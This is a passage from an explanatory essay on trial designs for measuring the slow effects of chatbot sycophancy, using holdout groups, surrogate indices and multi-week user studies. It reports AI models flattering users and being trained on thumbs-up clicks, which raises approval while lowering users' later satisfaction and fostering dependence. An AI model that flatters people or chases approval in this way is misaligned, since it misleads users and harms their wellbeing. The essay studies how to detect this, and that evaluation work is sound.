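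About 95% of these paid participants answered the second survey. Ordinary users are much less likely to, and the missing answers can reverse a result. Suppose each model has 1,000 users, and a month later 70% of the old model's users are content but only 60% of the new model's are. For both models, 40% of content users answer the survey. Among discontented users, 20% answer for the old model but only 10% for the new one, because more of them have stopped using it. Among people who answer, 82% of the old model's users are content and 86% of the new model's, so the worse model looks better. The developer could take the new model's lower response rate (28%, against 34% for the old one) as a warning, and pay a random sample of the people who didn't reply to take part.

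Users don't notice some faults even after a month. Reviewers who had no part in the conversations can look for these faults by reading samples from both groups without knowing which model wrote them. Reviewers usually know only one side of a personal dispute, so they should answer narrow questions, such as whether the reply mentions the main risk or claims to know an absent person's motives. The most useful measure is how many conversations the user rated highly but the reviewer marked as seriously flawed. If these become more common as approval rises, some of the extra approval probably comes from worse answers. Reviewers see private conversations, so users need to give consent and identifying details need to be removed.

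### Splitting the results

The developer should also split the results by type of use and by how vulnerable users are. These groups have to be defined using information collected before the trial. If a flattering model draws more people into talking about their relationships, the users who discuss relationships will be different kinds of people in the two halves of the trial. Comparing them would then undo the randomisation.

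A trial must be large to measure effects on a small group of users. To detect a rise from 10% to 13% in the share of people who regret following advice, a developer needs about 1,800 people from the group on each model. If the group makes up 2% of users, the trial needs 90,000 users per model, or 300,000 if only 30% answer the survey. It's cheaper to ask for volunteers, give them a short questionnaire about loneliness or dependence, and recruit more heavily from the group of interest.

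### Keeping some users on the old model

Google faced a similar problem with advertisements. Showing more of them can look profitable in a short test, but people who see many poor advertisements learn to ignore them. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't isolate this learning, because the direct effect of the extra advertisements shifts with the seasons and with other updates. Even small shifts can be larger than the slow change in users.

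Their first solution is a *post-period*, in which both groups get the same system after the trial. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they experienced earlier. Because this measures the effect only after the trial ends, they added a second comparison during the trial. Each day they gave the new system to a fresh random sample of users who normally had the old one, and compared these users with those who had been on the new system all along.

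The same design would suit a chatbot. In this invented example, the trial has been running for six weeks:

| Model used today | Model used before | Approval today |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 80% |
| New | Old | 88% |
| New | New | 83% |

Among people using the new model for the first time, approval is eight points higher than for the old one. Among people who have used it for six weeks, the gain is only three points. A one-day test would have found only the eight-point gain.

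Google's long studies usually lasted about three months. Across ten changes to the advertising system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along roughly exponential curves with a common learning rate. With such a rate, the share of the final change that has appeared after t days is

1 − e^(−t/τ)

If τ were 30 days, 63% of the change would have appeared after a month and 95% after three. Google used its findings to change how it ranked advertisements and to cut the number shown on mobile phones by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that these changes benefited both users and the business. It is unknown whether people tire of flattery at a similarly regular rate.

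If a chatbot uses memories of earlier conversations, the two groups still don't get identical treatment in the post-period, because one group's stored memories come from a flattering model. The developer would have to switch memory off or clear it to measure changes in the users alone. People who left during the trial would also be missing from the post-period data, so the developer has to count them separately.

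A *holdout group* stays on an old version while everyone else receives updates. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* reports that Facebook keeps such a group out of all its experiments to measure their cumulative effect. A holdout group could also reveal slow drift in a chatbot. If ten updates each made flattery half a percentage point more common, each might pass a comparison with the version before it, but comparing the latest version with the holdout group's would show the full five-point rise.

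The developer can't tell from a holdout which update caused a difference. A holdout also keeps some users from getting improvements. Because the developer can't fairly withhold urgent safety repairs from those users, the old version changes a little too, which makes the comparison less clean.

### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

Few developers will wait months for every result. Economists have a method for estimating late effects sooner, which Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) set out in *The Surrogate Index*. It needs a short trial, and separate older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome. In its simplest form it has three steps:

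1. Use the trial to estimate the effect on each early measure, such as approval on the day and satisfaction a week later.
2. Use the older records to estimate how much each early measure contributes to predicting the late outcome.
3. Multiply each effect by its contribution and add up the results.

The method gives the correct average effect under three conditions. First, the two groups in the trial must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measures must predict the late outcome in the trial just as they did in the older records. Third, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the early measures, which is called the *surrogate condition*. If two users have the same early results, knowing which model each one used should not help predict how they feel months later.

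Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training experiment in California. They set aside the later results from one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. With data from only the first six quarters, their estimate came close to the programme's actual effect on employment over nine years. Its standard errors were 35% smaller than those of an estimate based on the full nine years of outcomes.

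Training a chatbot on one of the early measures is likely to break the surrogate condition. Suppose that in the older records, 70% of users who gave a thumbs-up were still satisfied after a month, compared with 30% of the others. The old model gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users, so its late satisfaction is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%

A new model trained on thumbs-up clicks raises approval to 80%, so the index predicts

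0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

But suppose the extra approval comes entirely from flattery. The 20% of users it won over get no more lasting benefit than before, so only 30% of them are satisfied after a month. Flattery has also displaced some useful criticism, and among the 60% who would have approved anyway, late satisfaction falls from 70% to 60%. The actual result is

0.6 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.2 × 30% = 48%

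The index predicts that satisfaction will rise by eight points, but it falls by six. With the new model, the chance that a user who gives a thumbs-up will later be satisfied drops from 70% to 52.5%.

The developer can't discover this from the short trial and the older records, because the records don't show how users of the new model feel later. Athey and colleagues recognise that researchers may doubt the surrogate condition in any single case, and suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies. For a chatbot, an entry in that library would be reliable only for models trained in a similar way. A developer who adds a reward for thumbs-up clicks needs at least one long trial of a model trained with that reward before trusting the old index again.

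The index is harder to game if it includes early measures that flattery should lower, such as the blind reviewers' scores. Meta's predictor of hearts doesn't serve the same purpose as the index, however accurate it is, because it doesn't relate hearts to anything that happens later.

### What trials lasting several weeks have found

The most direct evidence on flattery over time comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks. People consistently rated the sycophantic version as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one, so developers who relied on reactions to each conversation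 would have chosen it.

Yet its users were less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic chatbot would be less satisfied about 56% of the time. They didn't spend less time with others, and the version they used made no difference to their emotional well-being.

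The group without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, so its satisfaction during the three weeks can't be compared with that of the chatbot groups. The neutral chatbot may have raised satisfaction, or the sycophantic one may have lowered it. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where validation is most likely to do harm. The chatbots had no memory of earlier conversations.

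A developer could look for an effect of this size at moderate cost, with about 400 completed surveys per model. The trial would need somewhat more if each person answered only once, because averaging answers over three weeks removes some of the noise.

Letting users choose between styles might not protect them. In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. These people tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than those who chose another version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. In the three-week trial, the main effects were no stronger among people with weak social networks, so a developer who monitored only isolated users could miss effects on other users.

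Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a Llama model encouraged friendship with its users. In their main trial, 2,028 people in the UK talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap was about four points. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed at any stage. Kirk and colleagues conclude that developers typically train on short-term preferences, which overestimate how much people will like this behaviour later.

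People with the friendlier versions were nonetheless sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship (by about six points on each scale), with no measurable gain in emotional or social health. The researchers classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency because they came to like the chatbot less but miss it more. That figure means little by itself, because sorting people by whether two noisy measures went up or down would put about a quarter of them in each of the four groups by chance. The pattern was more common with the friendlier versions, by about one extra person in every 23, which is better evidence.

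*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which MIT and OpenAI researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned text or one of two voice styles, and personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. People who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for how they had started. But this is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to talk instead of being randomly assigned an amount of time.

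Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every participant had a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season could explain the change. Voice users did a little better than text users in an analysis that adjusted for time spent. But voice made people talk for longer, so adjusting for time meant comparing different kinds of people. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the minimum, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

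In September 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported a trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026, *Tailored to you*). The chatbot had either a memory of their earlier conversations, a profile from a questionnaire, or no information about them. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so answering the same questions every day may account for some of the change. The researchers also dropped anyone who missed a session, which could have removed the people who liked the chatbot least.

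All of these studies paid people to take part and told them how much to use the chatbot, so they can measure how feelings change with exposure, but not whether people would have come back on their own.

### Which checks have to come first

OpenAI released a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks. At that pace, a three-month trial would often end after the next update had replaced the model being studied. Developers therefore can't base every release decision on a long trial. Long trials are better suited to checking whether the quick measures used for those decisions still predict outcomes that matter.

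Return visits may be a misleading long-term measure, because Kirk's results suggest that people may want to continue with a chatbot they like less than they used to. Han and colleagues suggest retention as a future training target, although they warn that it is hard to model. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* points out that A/B tests usually optimise for retention anyway, so developers should at least ask returning users whether they would prefer to use the chatbot less. It would be a bad sign if return visits rose and more people said yes.

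A trial also exposes people to the fault it is meant to detect. If 1% of a product's 100 million users get a model that seriously misleads one person in 10,000, the trial harms about 100 people. A smaller trial harms fewer people but can miss the problem. If none of 3,000 users is seriously harmed, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

The cheaper and safer checks should therefore come first:

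1. Run the tests for flattery and harmful advice on simulated users, including dependent ones, and on replayed conversations.
2. Settle any concerns from expert testers.
3. Try the model on a small group of informed adult volunteers, with someone reading the conversations.
4. Start a limited A/B test, with written rules for stopping it.
5. Release more widely, but keep a holdout group and send the delayed surveys.

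The volunteer stage can reveal problems that simulated users miss. Akbulut and colleagues first ran a two-day pilot with 119 people, saw the model heightening the emotion in some conversations, and rewrote its instructions before the main trial. Luettgau and colleagues had a second model check every reply and replace any it judged harmful. Without this check, 22 of their 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. But if the released product won't have the same check, the trial tests a safer system than the one users will get.

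Clear signs of harm justify ending a trial as early as its second day, but high approval in the first week is not a reason to stop, because that is when Kirk's friendlier chatbots had their largest advantage.
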